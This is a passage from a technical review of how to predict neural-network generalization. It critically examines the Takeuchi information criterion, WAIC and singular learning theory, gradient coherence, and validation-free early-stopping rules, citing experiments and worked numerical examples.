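Most of H's eigenvalues are close to zero in trained networks, so its inverse is unstable. Thomas and colleagues ignored every direction in which the curvature was below a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. With a lower cut-off the estimates were sometimes very noisy, and with a higher one they were much too small. The magnitude of TIC therefore depends partly on the cut-off, which is not determined by the theory.

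The cut-off also makes TIC sensitive to rescaling the weights, because rescaling can change which eigenvalues fall below it. If H were invertible, rescaling would leave tr(H⁻¹C) unchanged at a minimum of the loss, because H and C transform in the same way there.

### What the trace ratio measures

Thomas and colleagues also tried two substitutes that take less computation. Replacing H with F, to give tr(F⁻¹C), lost almost no accuracy. The other, tr(C)/tr(F), needs no matrix inverse. It worked best when the gap was large and tended to overestimate small gaps.

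The ratio tr(C)/tr(F) is a reasonable substitute for tr(F⁻¹C) if C and F differ mainly in scale. If C = βF and F has k directions with non-zero curvature, then tr(F⁻¹C) is kβ and the ratio is β. The ratio can then rank networks with similar k, but it does not give the size of the generalization gap. In the experiments, the offset between the ratio and the gap varied between datasets.

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, attributes a few large eigenvalues of F to the average gradients of the classes and a bulk of many small ones to variation within classes. With few classes, the bulk dominates the trace. For example, Papyan's formulas for a logistic classifier can be applied to ten classes and 1,000 input features, with unit noise around class means that lie 10 units from the origin and a model that gives the correct class a probability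 of 0.9. Each of the ten largest eigenvalues is then about 1.02 and each bulk eigenvalue about 0.021, but the bulk still makes up 90% of the trace. The ratio therefore mostly reflects variation within classes and depends little on how well the network separates them, which Papyan considers important for generalization.

Papyan proves that the bulk eigenvalues in this model grow with misclassification, and uses this to explain why the ratio predicts the gap. The explanation seems incomplete, because the theorem concerns the probability that the model itself assigns to wrong classes, and a larger bulk in F would by itself raise tr(F), which is the denominator, and so lower the ratio.

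The numerator depends on the model's actual errors, and the ratio compares these with the errors expected from its predicted probabilities. On held-out data, the ratio therefore largely measures overconfidence. Overfitted networks tend to be overconfident on new examples, which would explain much of the ratio's correlation with the gap in loss.

### More than 5,000 networks

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained more than 5,000 networks across 15 combinations of 12 architectures and four datasets. Within each combination, they varied the learning rate, its schedule, the momentum and sometimes the weight decay, then compared TIC with the absolute difference between training and test loss.

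They expected TIC to work near the kernel regime. They used d/N, the number of parameters per training example, as a proxy for closeness to that regime. The table gives Kendall's τ between the trace ratio and the gap for nine of the combinations. TinyMNIST is a version of MNIST with smaller images, linear networks have no activation functions, and skip connections let a signal bypass a layer.

| Network | Dataset | d/N | τ |
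|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Three-layer, skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Three-layer linear, skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Two-layer | TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| Six-layer | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| Six-layer linear, skip connections | CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.77 |
| Small convolutional | MNIST | 269 | 0.55 |
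| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.73 |

The correlation was strong in every combination with more parameters than examples, but weak or negative in the small nonlinear networks. Two further experiments changed the ratio of parameters to examples, d/N, more directly. Widening the three-layer network with skip connections until d/N reached 13.9 raised τ from −0.14 to 0.66. Cutting the TinyMNIST training set to 5% of its size raised τ for a three-layer linear network from 0.24 to 0.62. In the MNIST and CIFAR experiments, the traces of H, F and C did not individually correlate with the gap, so the correlation depended on combining noise and curvature.

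These results do not establish that the kernel regime is the reason. Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge that a large d/N does not guarantee that regime, and they did not measure how much the kernel changed during training. The widened VGG-11 from the lazy-training experiment had far more parameters than examples, yet training it normally gave very different results from training its linearized version. The gap may simply be easier to predict when networks have enough parameters to overfit.

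The comparison within each combination may also have been easy. For ResNet-8, the learning rate ranged from 0.000001 to 10, and networks at the low end probably barely trained and so had almost no gap. A measure could score well by separating these networks from overfitted ones, even if it couldn't distinguish between two reasonable settings. Naganuma and colleagues trained all the networks without batch normalization or data augmentation to stay closer to the kernel regime, so the results may not carry over to ordinary training recipes.

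### Approximations and their cost

Naganuma and colleagues used only diagonals or trace ratios for the practical networks because an exact Hessian for their ResNet-8 would need over 200 terabytes of memory, while a large graphics processor of the time had 80 gigabytes. On a small two-layer network, the exact calculation with H and C took 105 seconds, the diagonal version with F took 3.7, and the trace ratio took 1.9. For VGG-16, which has about 134 million parameters, the diagonal version took 13 seconds and the trace ratio took 11.

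The approximations can reverse the sign of the correlation. For the two-layer network, τ was 0.38 with full matrices and 0.37 with per-layer blocks, but −0.23 with diagonals and −0.31 with the trace ratio. The inverted correlation in the table therefore comes from the approximation. For the three-layer network without skip connections, τ was already −0.43 with full matrices. Naganuma and colleagues conclude that approximation does not change the correlation significantly, which is true of their linear networks but not of the two-layer one.

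The trace ratio also changes when weights are rescaled. Suppose two weights have Fisher entries of 1 and 1 and entries in C of 1 and 3. The diagonal version of the penalty is proportional to 1 + 3 = 4, and the trace ratio is 2. In a ReLU network, making the first weight ten times larger and the second ten times smaller can leave the network's function unchanged. This divides the first weight's entries by 100 and multiplies the second's by 100. The diagonal version still gives 4, but the trace ratio rises to almost 3.

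The formulas in this paper need two corrections. The main formula for TIC omits the division by N, because the appendix defines the penalty as N times the gap. The omission does not affect rankings at a fixed training-set size, but in the mean-estimation example it would give a gap of 10 instead of 0.01. The paper also states that H and F are exactly equal in ReLU classifiers, but only their within-layer blocks are. In Papyan's measurements, a fully trained VGG-11 still had negative Hessian eigenvalues, which F cannot have. This error does not affect the diagonal and trace-ratio versions, which use only diagonal entries.

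### Held-out labels in the estimate

Both studies computed TIC on held-out data. Thomas and colleagues used 5,000 test images in the SVHN experiments and the test set in the wider comparison, and Naganuma and colleagues used validation data. This is a reasonable test of the theory, since the derivation requires H and C on the full data distribution, but it makes the results much weaker evidence that TIC can predict the generalization gap.

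Held-out labels are used to compute C. If a network makes confident mistakes on new examples, its held-out loss is large, and so are its gradients on those examples, which make C large. Someone who has those labels can get the gap without any matrices by subtracting the training loss from the held-out loss. Neither study shows that TIC estimates the gap better than this subtraction does on the same examples. Their results support an explanation of where the gap comes from, but they do not show how to do without a validation set.

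Computing the trace ratio on training data instead creates a different problem. Once the network fits its labels, C shrinks faster than F, so the ratio approaches zero whether the labels are real or random, even though a network trained on random labels has a very large generalization gap.

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) computed the diagonal version of TIC without test data for three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared it with the generalization gap using Ψ, the rank correlation averaged over groups of runs that differ in one hyperparameter.

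| | Ψ, ordinary test images | Ψ, corrupted images | Ψ, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIC penalty | −0.008 | 0.156 | 0.229 |
| Trace of H | 0.034 | 0.169 | 0.247 |

TIC had essentially no relationship with the ordinary gap, and adding gradient noise to the curvature did not help on any of the three kinds of image. The average combines opposite effects, since the correlation was 0.32 among runs that differed only in learning rate and −0.23 among runs that differed only in weight decay. The test is somewhat unfair to TIC, because the study measures gaps in accuracy and TIC estimates a gap in loss, but it is the closest available test of what a user without held-out labels would get.

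The evidence that TIC is useful in practice comes from one hyperparameter search. Naganuma and colleagues tuned ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 using successive halving, which starts many runs and repeatedly drops the worst. The search kept the best setting when TIC was the criterion and the third best when validation loss was. They argue that TIC is more stable because, in models that meet its assumptions, it approximates leave-one-out cross-validation, which requires a separate training run for each training example. With only one search, the difference could be due to chance.

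### Why degenerate matrices break the derivation

The second step of the derivation multiplies by H⁻¹, which does not exist if the loss is flat in some direction. Some flat directions are harmless. For example, rescaling two layers of a ReLU network changes no prediction, so the gradient noise in that direction is also zero, and one can leave it out.

Other cases have no such remedy. Consider a model with logit z = w₂w₁x and data for which the best possible logit is always zero. Every point with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is then a minimum, so the minima form two crossing lines. At the crossing, the gradient of z is zero for every input, so every entry of F is zero. But moving both weights away from zero changes the predictions. The excess loss grows as (w₁w₂)², which no quadratic function can approximate, so the derivation fails at the first step that uses curvature.

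Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and F is invertible, and singular otherwise. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that most machine-learning models are singular, and that their degenerate points strongly affect learning even though they occupy zero volume in parameter space.

Naganuma and colleagues argue that the kernel regime restores the regular conditions, partly because F has the same eigenvalues as the neural tangent kernel, which are all positive. But the two matrices share only their non-zero eigenvalues. With ten classes, each training image contributes at most nine independent directions to F, so for VGG-16 with 40,000 training images, at most 360,000 of F's 134 million eigenvalues are non-zero. Training in the kernel regime does reach a unique solution from a given starting point, but many other solutions fit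 equally well. The derivation also needs N to be much larger than d, while the experiments worked best in the opposite case. The theory therefore doesn't support their positive results.

### What singular learning theory offers instead

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, λ. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ. For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, the width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. For the two crossing lines, λ = ½, and the volume has an extra logarithmic factor. Apart from that factor, the two-parameter model has the same complexity as an ordinary model with one parameter.

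According to a theorem described in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the leading term of the expected Bayesian generalization error is λ/N, where λ is the coefficient. In a regular, correct model this is d/(2N), the same increase in held-out loss as in the third step of the TIC derivation. The error is called Bayesian because the prediction averages over the posterior, a distribution that gives more weight to parameters that fit the data better.

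Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) introduces the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) for both regular and singular models. The WAIC penalty is the variance of each training example's loss across parameter vectors drawn from the posterior, averaged over the examples. In a regular model, the posterior covariance is about H⁻¹/N, so the loss on example i has a variance of about g_iᵀH⁻¹g_i/N. Averaging this over the examples gives tr(H⁻¹C)/N, the TIC penalty. Computing WAIC doesn't require inverting a matrix, so it can still be used when H is singular. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) proves that, under its conditions, the expected WAIC matches the expected held-out loss up to an error that shrinks faster than 1/N.

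WAIC requires sampling from the posterior, which Naganuma and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for large networks. They point to work by Okuno and Yano that approximates the WAIC penalty using noisy gradient steps, without second derivatives. Nakai and colleagues used a simpler method, drawing their samples by random dropout or by adding noise to the weights. The resulting penalty had a Ψ of −0.083 with the ordinary gap on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than TIC. That result may reflect the sampling method more than WAIC itself. Even with better sampling, though, the theorems apply to predictions averaged over a posterior, while most users run the single set of parameters that SGD found.

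## Coherence on real and random data

The Takeuchi criterion and its successors describe a network at one set of parameters, usually the final one. The coherent-gradients hypothesis is about the training process. Under this hypothesis, a network generalizes when many training examples push its parameters in the same directions, and memorizes when each example pushes them in a different direction.

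### The hypothesis

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, starts from a comparison with decision trees. The usual algorithm for building a tree splits the training set into groups of similar examples. If it finds no similarities, it eventually gives each example its own leaf, and the tree then fits the training set perfectly but generalizes poorly. Chatterjee proposes that gradient descent works in a similar way:

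1. Similar examples have similar gradients.
2. The average gradient is strongest in directions that many examples share, because their contributions add up there.
3. Each step moves the parameters in proportion to the average gradient, so they change fastest in the shared directions.
4. Training therefore favours changes that help many examples over changes that help only one.

Algorithmic stability links coherence to generalization. Removing one training example hardly affects a gradient direction that many other examples share, but it can eliminate a direction that no other example shares.

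The hypothesis is hard to test directly because the similarity of two examples depends on the network's parameters, which change during training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from changing the data or the training algorithm and checking whether generalization changes as the hypothesis predicts.

### ResNet-50 on photographs and noise

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 once on ImageNet and once on a version with every image replaced by random noise. Both runs used plain SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.5, a batch size of 4,096 and no explicit regularization. Both networks reached almost perfect training accuracy, but only the one trained on photographs generalized. The table shows m-coherence, which is roughly the number of examples helped by a gradient step on one example, measured on 50,000 training examples.

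| Stage of training | Photographs | Noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Early | About 1 | About 1 |
| Peak | About 40 | Usually below 5 |
| End | About 1 | About 1 |

On photographs, m-coherence stayed around 20 while the loss was falling. The runs on real and random data differ as the hypothesis predicts, but only in the middle of training. The first few steps, which the table leaves out, are also uninformative. Early in AlexNet's training, a step on one example reduced the loss on thousands of others even when the images were noise, because the gradients of all the examples corrected the same faults in the initialization.

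The values for noise are also higher than they would be if m-coherence measured generalization directly. For an m-coherence of 5, the one-step formula from the theory section predicts that 80% of the training improvement will carry over to unseen examples. Almost none of it can carry over here, because the images contain nothing to learn. The formula assumes that the network has not yet trained on the examples, but by this stage it has.

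Coherence falls late in training because the gradients of fitted examples shrink. The earlier rise is harder to explain, but Chatterjee and Zielinski show how depth can contribute. If we replace each weight of the linear model for the "real" dataset of four examples with a product of two weights, both starting at 0.01, the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight in its pair, so large weights grow faster than small ones. With small steps, the shared weights reach about 0.16 by the time the private ones have doubled to 0.02, and m-coherence has risen from 2.5 to about 3.95, close to its maximum of 4. At the end of training, the shared feature has a total weight of 0.999 and each private feature has 0.001, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in the linear model.

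Coherence usually rises and then falls on both real and random data, so the rise alone is not a sign of generalization. Between the two ResNet-50 runs, coherence differed only in the height of its peak.

### AlexNet and the layer-by-layer reply

When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet on noise images, m-coherence reached 40, the same as ResNet-50's peak on photographs. AlexNet's peak on photographs was more than twice as high and came much earlier, so coherence still ranked the two datasets correctly within this architecture. But an m-coherence of 40 on 50,000 examples can evidently occur both in a network that generalizes and in one that has only memorized noise.

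Chatterjee and Zielinski reply that averaging over the whole network obscures a difference in AlexNet's first layer, where m-coherence was far lower on noise (about 1) than on photographs. In the later, fully connected layers, coherence was similar for both.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear network has one hidden unit and trains on the "random" dataset, in which no two examples share a feature. All weights start at 0.01. Each example trains its own first-layer weight, so m-coherence in that layer is 1. But all four training examples use the same output weight and push it upwards, so m-coherence in the second layer is 4, the maximum. Near the end of training with small steps, m-coherence for the whole network is 1.6. The output for the held-out example, whose first-layer weight never changed, is −0.014 instead of −1.

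High coherence in a later layer may therefore mean only that an earlier layer has already memorized the examples. This explanation is convincing for noise images, which have no common edges or textures for the first layer to detect. It is less useful as a general test because a user would have to know which layer to examine. With real images and random labels, for example, the first layer could learn ordinary visual features while later layers memorize the examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the whole-network measure "a blunt instrument" and consider finding a better one an important open problem.

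### Random labels

Random labels provide a stricter comparison than noise images because the inputs stay the same. Chatterjee and Zielinski ran this test with a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST, AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and both AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They report differences in coherence similar to those in the main experiment, but only as curves, without peak values. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with half the labels randomized. The correctly labelled examples had higher coherence than the mislabelled ones, and the network learned them much faster.

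Chatterjee had earlier studied this difference in learning speed by training a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on five versions of MNIST, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels shuffled. The network eventually reached 100% training accuracy on all of them, but took longer when more labels were shuffled. When the data mixed correct and shuffled labels, it learned the correctly labelled examples first.

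To see which examples were driving training, Chatterjee split the total gradient G into the sum over correctly labelled examples, G_c, and the sum over mislabelled ones, G_w. The loss reduction from a small step is proportional to

|G|² = G·G_c + G·G_w

so each term gives one group's contribution. With 25% or 50% noise, the correctly labelled examples contributed more at first, but the mislabelled ones overtook them once the network had fitted most of the correct labels. This crossover disappeared when Chatterjee randomly reassigned which examples counted as mislabelled. With 75% noise there was no crossover, probably because the mislabelled examples were so numerous. The estimates used only 400 examples and 600 weights, and Chatterjee describes the difference in average contribution per example over the first ten steps as only somewhat significant.

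### Easy and hard examples

If shared gradients speed up learning, the examples that a network learns first should have the most in common with others. Chatterjee and Zielinski tested this by building two datasets from the ImageNet training set, an easy one of images that ResNet-50 reliably learns early and a hard one of images it learns late. Each had 500,000 training and 50,000 test images. The easy set had much higher coherence and a smaller generalization gap.

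Chatterjee and Zielinski trained networks on one image at a time to test whether easy images are learned faster simply because they have larger gradients, rather than because other images help. The number of steps needed did not differ significantly between easy and hard images, so the easy images' advantage appeared only when the network trained on many of them together.

They also found that a network trained on the hard set was only 17% accurate on easy test images, while one trained on the easy set reached 71%. This is evidence against the simple explanation that hard images lie near the boundaries between classes and easy ones lie far from them. If that were true, a network that learned the boundaries from hard images should have classified the easy ones correctly.

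### Suppressing weakly shared directions

Chatterjee tested whether weakly shared gradient directions cause memorization, since correlations between coherence and generalization do not show this. The test modified SGD to limit the influence of unusual gradients through winsorization. For each parameter, winsorization sorts the gradients of the examples in the batch and replaces the c largest and c smallest with the nearest remaining values. For example, if one example in a batch of 100 has a gradient of 10 for some parameter and the other 99 have zero, the ordinary average is 0.1, but with c = 1 it is 0. If all 100 have a gradient of 0.1, the average is 0.1 with or without winsorization.

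Chatterjee trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST for 100 epochs, with c set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. When 25% of the labels are shuffled, about 77.5% are still correct, because some shuffled labels are right by chance. With c above 1, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, so the network showed no sign of memorizing the wrong ones. Overfitting also grew more slowly as c increased.

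The accuracy gap needs adjusting here because the test labels are clean. A network that learned only the true pattern would have 77.5% training accuracy and 100% test accuracy, a gap of −22.5 points. Chatterjee corrects for this by comparing training accuracy to the accuracy expected on test data with the same label noise.

With strong winsorization, training accuracy could fall below the share of correct labels, and both training and test accuracy sometimes peaked and then declined. One reason is that the modified step is not always a descent direction for the training loss.

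Storing a gradient for each ImageNet example takes too much memory, so Chatterjee and Zielinski used a method that needs less. They computed the average gradients of three batches of 256 images, then updated each parameter with the median of its three values. If only one batch has a nonzero gradient for a parameter, the median is zero. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the average instead of the median. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 after 90 epochs, with test accuracies inferred from the reported figures.

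| Training images | Update | Training accuracy | Gap | Implied test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real | Average | About 100% | 47.15 points | About 53% |
| All real | Median | Almost 100% | 43.34 points | At most 57% |
| Half replaced by noise | Average | About 100% | 77.13 points | About 23% |
| Half replaced by noise | Median | Just under 50% | 25.90 points | At most 24% |

When half the images were replaced by noise, the network trained with median gradients learned the real images well but not the noise. When all the images were noise, it learned nothing, while the network trained with average gradients memorized them. This is strong evidence that memorization depends on gradient directions that few examples share.

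The evidence that suppressing those directions improves test accuracy is weaker. In the half-noise experiment, the gap shrank by 51 points, but test accuracy rose by about one point at most. Nearly all of that reduction came from not fitting the noise images, which do not resemble anything in the test set. The comparison on real images is more informative because both networks fitted almost all their training data. In that comparison, the median narrowed the gap by about 4 points. The method also needs careful tuning, since larger batches weaken the median's effect and some learning rates made training unstable.

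### Stiffness within and between classes

Fort and colleagues provide independent evidence that gradients agree less as overfitting begins. They tracked stiffness, the average agreement between pairs of gradients, within and between classes. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on four image datasets, and a BERT language model fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

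In a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, a gradient step on one image initially helped only other images of the same class. Early in training, steps also began to help images of other classes, which suggests the network was learning features that several classes share. Once overfitting set in, stiffness within and between classes fell towards zero, and eventually a step on one image no longer reliably helped even other images of its own class. In BERT, stiffness within classes also started high and fell towards zero, but stiffness between classes started negative and rose towards zero.

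Shrinking gradients alone can lower alpha but not cosine stiffness, so a fall in cosine stiffness means that the gradient directions agree less. However, the training loss falls during the same period, so these curves do not distinguish the effects of overfitting from those of training in general.

### Larger initial weights

Mehta and colleagues changed generalization without changing the data, by increasing the initial weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. With a sine activation function, the network still reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell steadily to chance as the initial weights grew. Ω, their measure of alignment between gradients of examples from the same class, also fell. They found this pattern on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with the other settings fixed.

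The theory for the sine network explains why the gradients stop agreeing. If the first-layer weights W have standard deviation σ, and the layer has h units, the expected inner product between the hidden activations for inputs x and x′ satisfies

|E[sin(Wx)·sin(Wx′)]| ≤ h exp(−σ²|x − x′|²/2)

For inputs a distance of 1 apart, the exponential factor is 0.61 at σ = 1 and about 0.000004 at σ = 5. The gradients of the output weights are proportional to these activations. With large initial weights, these gradients are almost orthogonal for any two different images, so training on one image has almost no effect on the network's output for another.

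ReLU networks showed a smaller decline in both alignment and test accuracy, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to the loss function. When the logits are close to zero, the network gives every class nearly the same probability, so all examples of one class have the same gradient with respect to the logits. When the logits are very large, the network gives one class essentially all the probability. A correctly classified example then has no gradient, and a misclassified one has a gradient of −1 for the correct class and +1 for the predicted class. If two examples of the same class have different wrong predictions, their gradients have a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

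Besides lowering alignment, larger initial weights make training move the weights less relative to their starting size, which brings the network closer to the kernel regime. Low alignment and poor generalization could therefore both result from a failure to learn useful features. When the initial weights are already very small, reducing them further still raises alignment but no longer improves generalization.

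Mehta and colleagues also compared a simple network with convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and compared real labels with shuffled ones. Here they measured the alignment of the networks' internal activations instead of their gradients. The results are encouraging for alignment in general, but they are not evidence that gradient coherence can rank architectures.

### Clean and corrupted text

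*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* compares gradients in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on ordinary text and on text where the tokens to be predicted were replaced with random ones. The average cosine between gradients was 0.52 for two clean examples, but only 0.001 for two corrupted examples or for one of each. With half the examples corrupted, doubling the batch size from 4 to 8 multiplied the length of the summed clean gradient by 1.88 and the length of the summed corrupted gradient by 1.45. The factor would be 2 for identical gradients and 1.41 for orthogonal gradients of equal length.

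The contrast is large, but the measurement covers only the embedding layer of a randomly initialized model. In the standard GPT-2 design, that layer's matrix also scores the next tokens. An untrained model gives all tokens similar probabilities, so training it on almost any English text raises the scores of common words. Random sequences drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens have no such common words. The cosine of 0.52 may therefore mostly reflect word frequency, and it shows little about whether clean gradients stay aligned once the model has learned which words are common.

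The same paper also tested consistent rather than random label errors. It trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced, either by a random wrong class or always by the next class in the list.

| Wrong labels | Test accuracy, random errors | Test accuracy, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 90.18% | 91.28% |
| 33% | 89.19% | 87.99% |
| 50% | 85.35% | 40.72% |

The paper attributes the collapse at 50% wrong labels to coherent but incorrect gradients, which do not cancel out. But each class then has as many consistent wrong labels as correct ones, so no training method could tell from the labels which are right. With 33% wrong labels, consistent errors did barely more damage than random ones, and with 23% they did slightly less. The experiment also did not measure gradients, but it is a useful reminder that coherence measures agreement between examples, whether or not their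 labels are correct.

### When a few hard examples dominate

The hypothesis is most convincing early in training, when many examples still have large gradients. Later, a few hard examples can dominate. In the one-parameter logistic model with x = 1, an example has a gradient of length 0.01 if its correct label has a probability of 0.99, and 0.9 if that probability is 0.1. One hard example's gradient is then as large as the sum of 90 fitted examples' gradients that all point the same way. This happened in Chatterjee's MNIST experiment, where mislabelled examples contributed most of the loss reduction after the crossover, once the network had fitted the others.

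Chatterjee and Zielinski accept this and use it to explain why early stopping helps. It does not explain why networks trained to the end often generalize well anyway. For that, they argue that the gradients of mislabelled examples are too weak to interfere with those of the correct ones. If fitting a wrong label starts to undo a pattern that many examples depend on, the losses on those examples rise and their gradients combine to restore it. This is plausible when there are many more correct labels than wrong ones, but the interventions do not test it separately.

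Gradients from difficult examples may also be useful. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, found that networks that generalize well distinguish subclasses, such as kinds of flower, even when trained only on labels for the broader class. Carbonnelle traces this to neurons responding more and more strongly to some clusters within a class and less to others, and examines the role of difficult examples in this process. If difficult examples help a network find such clusters, suppressing a gradient direction that few examples share at a given moment may reduce held-out accuracy.

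Coherence (alpha) also falls to zero at convergence, however good the model is, because the average gradient is zero at any minimum of the training loss. A low final value is therefore not evidence of memorization.

Chatterjee and Zielinski also predict from their stability argument that, with a small enough learning rate, the generalization gap cannot shrink as training continues, because each further step can only reduce stability. Grokking appears to contradict this, since held-out accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. But many grokking experiments use weight decay or adaptive optimizers, which the argument does not cover, so grokking is not a clean counterexample.

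### Comparing datasets and comparing models

Coherence explains differences between datasets better than it ranks models trained on the same data. In their main experiments, Chatterjee and Zielinski changed only the data, keeping the architecture and training settings fixed, and coherence peaked higher on real data. Results across architectures were much less consistent, as the coherence of AlexNet on noise matched that of ResNet-50 on photographs.

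Training settings within one architecture can also affect coherence without affecting accuracy. Fort and colleagues trained networks at five learning rates and estimated how far apart two images of the same class could be before a gradient step on one stopped reducing the loss on the other. This distance was shorter at higher learning rates, even at the same training loss. Yet they describe the networks as equally accurate, so choosing the network with the longest distance would not have improved accuracy.

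The best evidence that these measures can rank models on one dataset is the initialization experiment by Mehta and colleagues, which varied one setting over a range that included very poor choices. Even there, Ω tracked test accuracy but gradient diversity did not. Chatterjee and Zielinski leave the use of coherence to evaluate architectures for future work.

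## Tracking the generalization gap without a validation set

The training loss usually keeps falling after a network begins to overfit, so without held-out data, deciding when to stop a run requires another signal from the training examples. Gradient coherence is a doubtful candidate because it usually rises and then falls whether the labels are real or random. Several groups have designed other gradient measures to track overfitting within a single run.

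### The distance between batch gradients

Forouzesh and Thiran (2021), in *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, start from the choice between two training batches, with average gradients g₁ and g₂:

1. A small step on batch 2 lowers the loss on batch 2 by about η|g₂|².
2. A step on batch 1 lowers the loss on batch 2 by about ηg₁·g₂.
3. Choosing batch 1 therefore costs batch 2 about ηg₂·(g₂ − g₁). Adding the cost to batch 1 of the opposite choice, ηg₁·(g₁ − g₂), gives η|g₁ − g₂|².

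Gradient disparity is the distance |g₁ − g₂| between the gradients of two training batches, averaged over all pairs from five batches. If the disparity is large at every step, the network is learning things that help one batch but not the others.

For independent batches of B examples, the expected squared distance between their gradients is 2tr(S)/B, where S is the gradient covariance, so gradient disparity measures gradient noise. Unlike alpha, it doesn't compare that noise with the mean gradient. To keep the disparity from shrinking as the loss falls, Forouzesh and Thiran divide each example's loss by the standard deviation of the losses in its batch before computing the gradients. They chose this scaling because it gave the highest correlation with test loss in one network (0.91, against 0.88 and 0.79 for two alternatives), so they used held-out data to design the measure.

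Their rule stops training once disparity has increased in five epochs, and a stricter version requires the five increases to be consecutive. Each measurement takes five extra batch gradients. The baseline, k-fold cross-validation, trains k networks that each hold out a different 1/k of the data, which takes about nine times as long as a single run when k is 10. The table shows test accuracy for both methods and for a third, which uses cross-validation to choose the stopping epoch and then retrains on all the data.

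| Training data | Network | Cross-validation | Cross-validation, then retraining | Gradient disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 CIFAR-10 images | VGG-13 | 35.98% | Not reported | 36.96% |
| 1,280 CIFAR-100 images, half the labels random | ResNet-18 | 1.59% | 1.68% | 3.68% |
| All of MNIST, half the labels random | AlexNet | 97.28% | 97.31% | 97.32% |

Retraining on all the data removes nearly all of the small difference on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100, so disparity must have given a better stopping time on CIFAR-100. However, the CIFAR-100 networks are barely more accurate than guessing, which would give 1%. Disparity also did slightly better on MRNet, a small set of knee scans that require medical expertise to label.

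Some of gradient disparity's advantage over cross-validation depends on the stopping rule. Forouzesh and Thiran tried 20 rules with different amounts of patience on a small CIFAR-100 training set without label noise. Average accuracy was 4.6% for cross-validation and 9.5% for disparity, but with the best rule for each method, it was 9.5% for cross-validation and 10.4% for disparity. With cross-validation, rules with low patience stopped training within the first three epochs.

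Their comparison with other gradient measures supports the doubts about coherence. For an AlexNet trained on MNIST with half the labels random, early stopping based on the cosine between gradients gave a test error of 35.7%, compared with 25.7% without early stopping and 17.9% with cross-validation. Disparity also did worse than training without early stopping in this experiment, with a test loss of 1.08 compared with 0.91.

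Disparity did not transfer well to larger runs. In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) found that stopping after five increases in disparity always ended training too early, while waiting for five consecutive increases usually failed to stop training. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet averaged 67.2% test accuracy when disparity was used for early stopping, compared with 73.0% when a validation set was used. Accuracy across the three disparity runs differed by almost 14 points.

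### A rule with its own threshold

An older method avoids the choice of patience. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, use the same starting point as the derivation of the Takeuchi criterion. At the minimum of the loss over the full data distribution, the gradient on M training examples is pure sampling noise, and the expected square of its kth entry is S_kk/M. Training should stop when the measured gradient is about that small:

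(1/d) Σ_k M g_k²/S_kk < 1

g_k²/S_kk is the gradient signal-to-noise ratio of parameter k, so the rule stops training when its average over the d parameters falls below 1/M. Estimating the variances makes each backward pass about 25% slower.

Mahsereci and colleagues tested the rule on a dataset of breast-tumour cells with 200 training examples. When they held out 60 of these for validation, the validation loss fell throughout the run, so it gave no stopping point. When they trained on all 200 and used the gradient rule, it stopped at an acceptable point, and the extra data made the test loss there lower than any the first run reached. On MNIST, however, a validation set of 10,000 images located the minimum of the test loss almost exactly. The gradient rule did at least as well in three SGD runs, but it stopped a full-batch run too early, at a test loss of 0.12 instead of 0.09.

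The rule assumes that training passes a better solution before it reaches the minimum of the training loss. If the run cannot overfit, the rule stops it too early. *Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation* (2021) also objects that such gradient statistics are valid only for plain gradient descent or SGD, not for optimizers with momentum. However, Forouzesh and Thiran report that disparity works with momentum and with Adam.

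### Alignment with the weights

Gradient-Weight Alignment (GWA) compares each example's gradient with the weights instead of with other gradients. The alignment of example i, γ_i, is the cosine between −g_i, the direction in which a step on that example moves the weights, and the weight vector w. Then

GWA = mean(γ) / (κ + 1.2)

Here κ is the excess kurtosis of the alignments, which is 0 for a normal distribution and higher if a few examples have extreme values. The idea comes from a theorem about perfectly classifiable data, for which the gradients eventually point along the weights.

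Hölzl and colleagues compute GWA only for the last layer. With two classes and no bias terms, the definition then simplifies to

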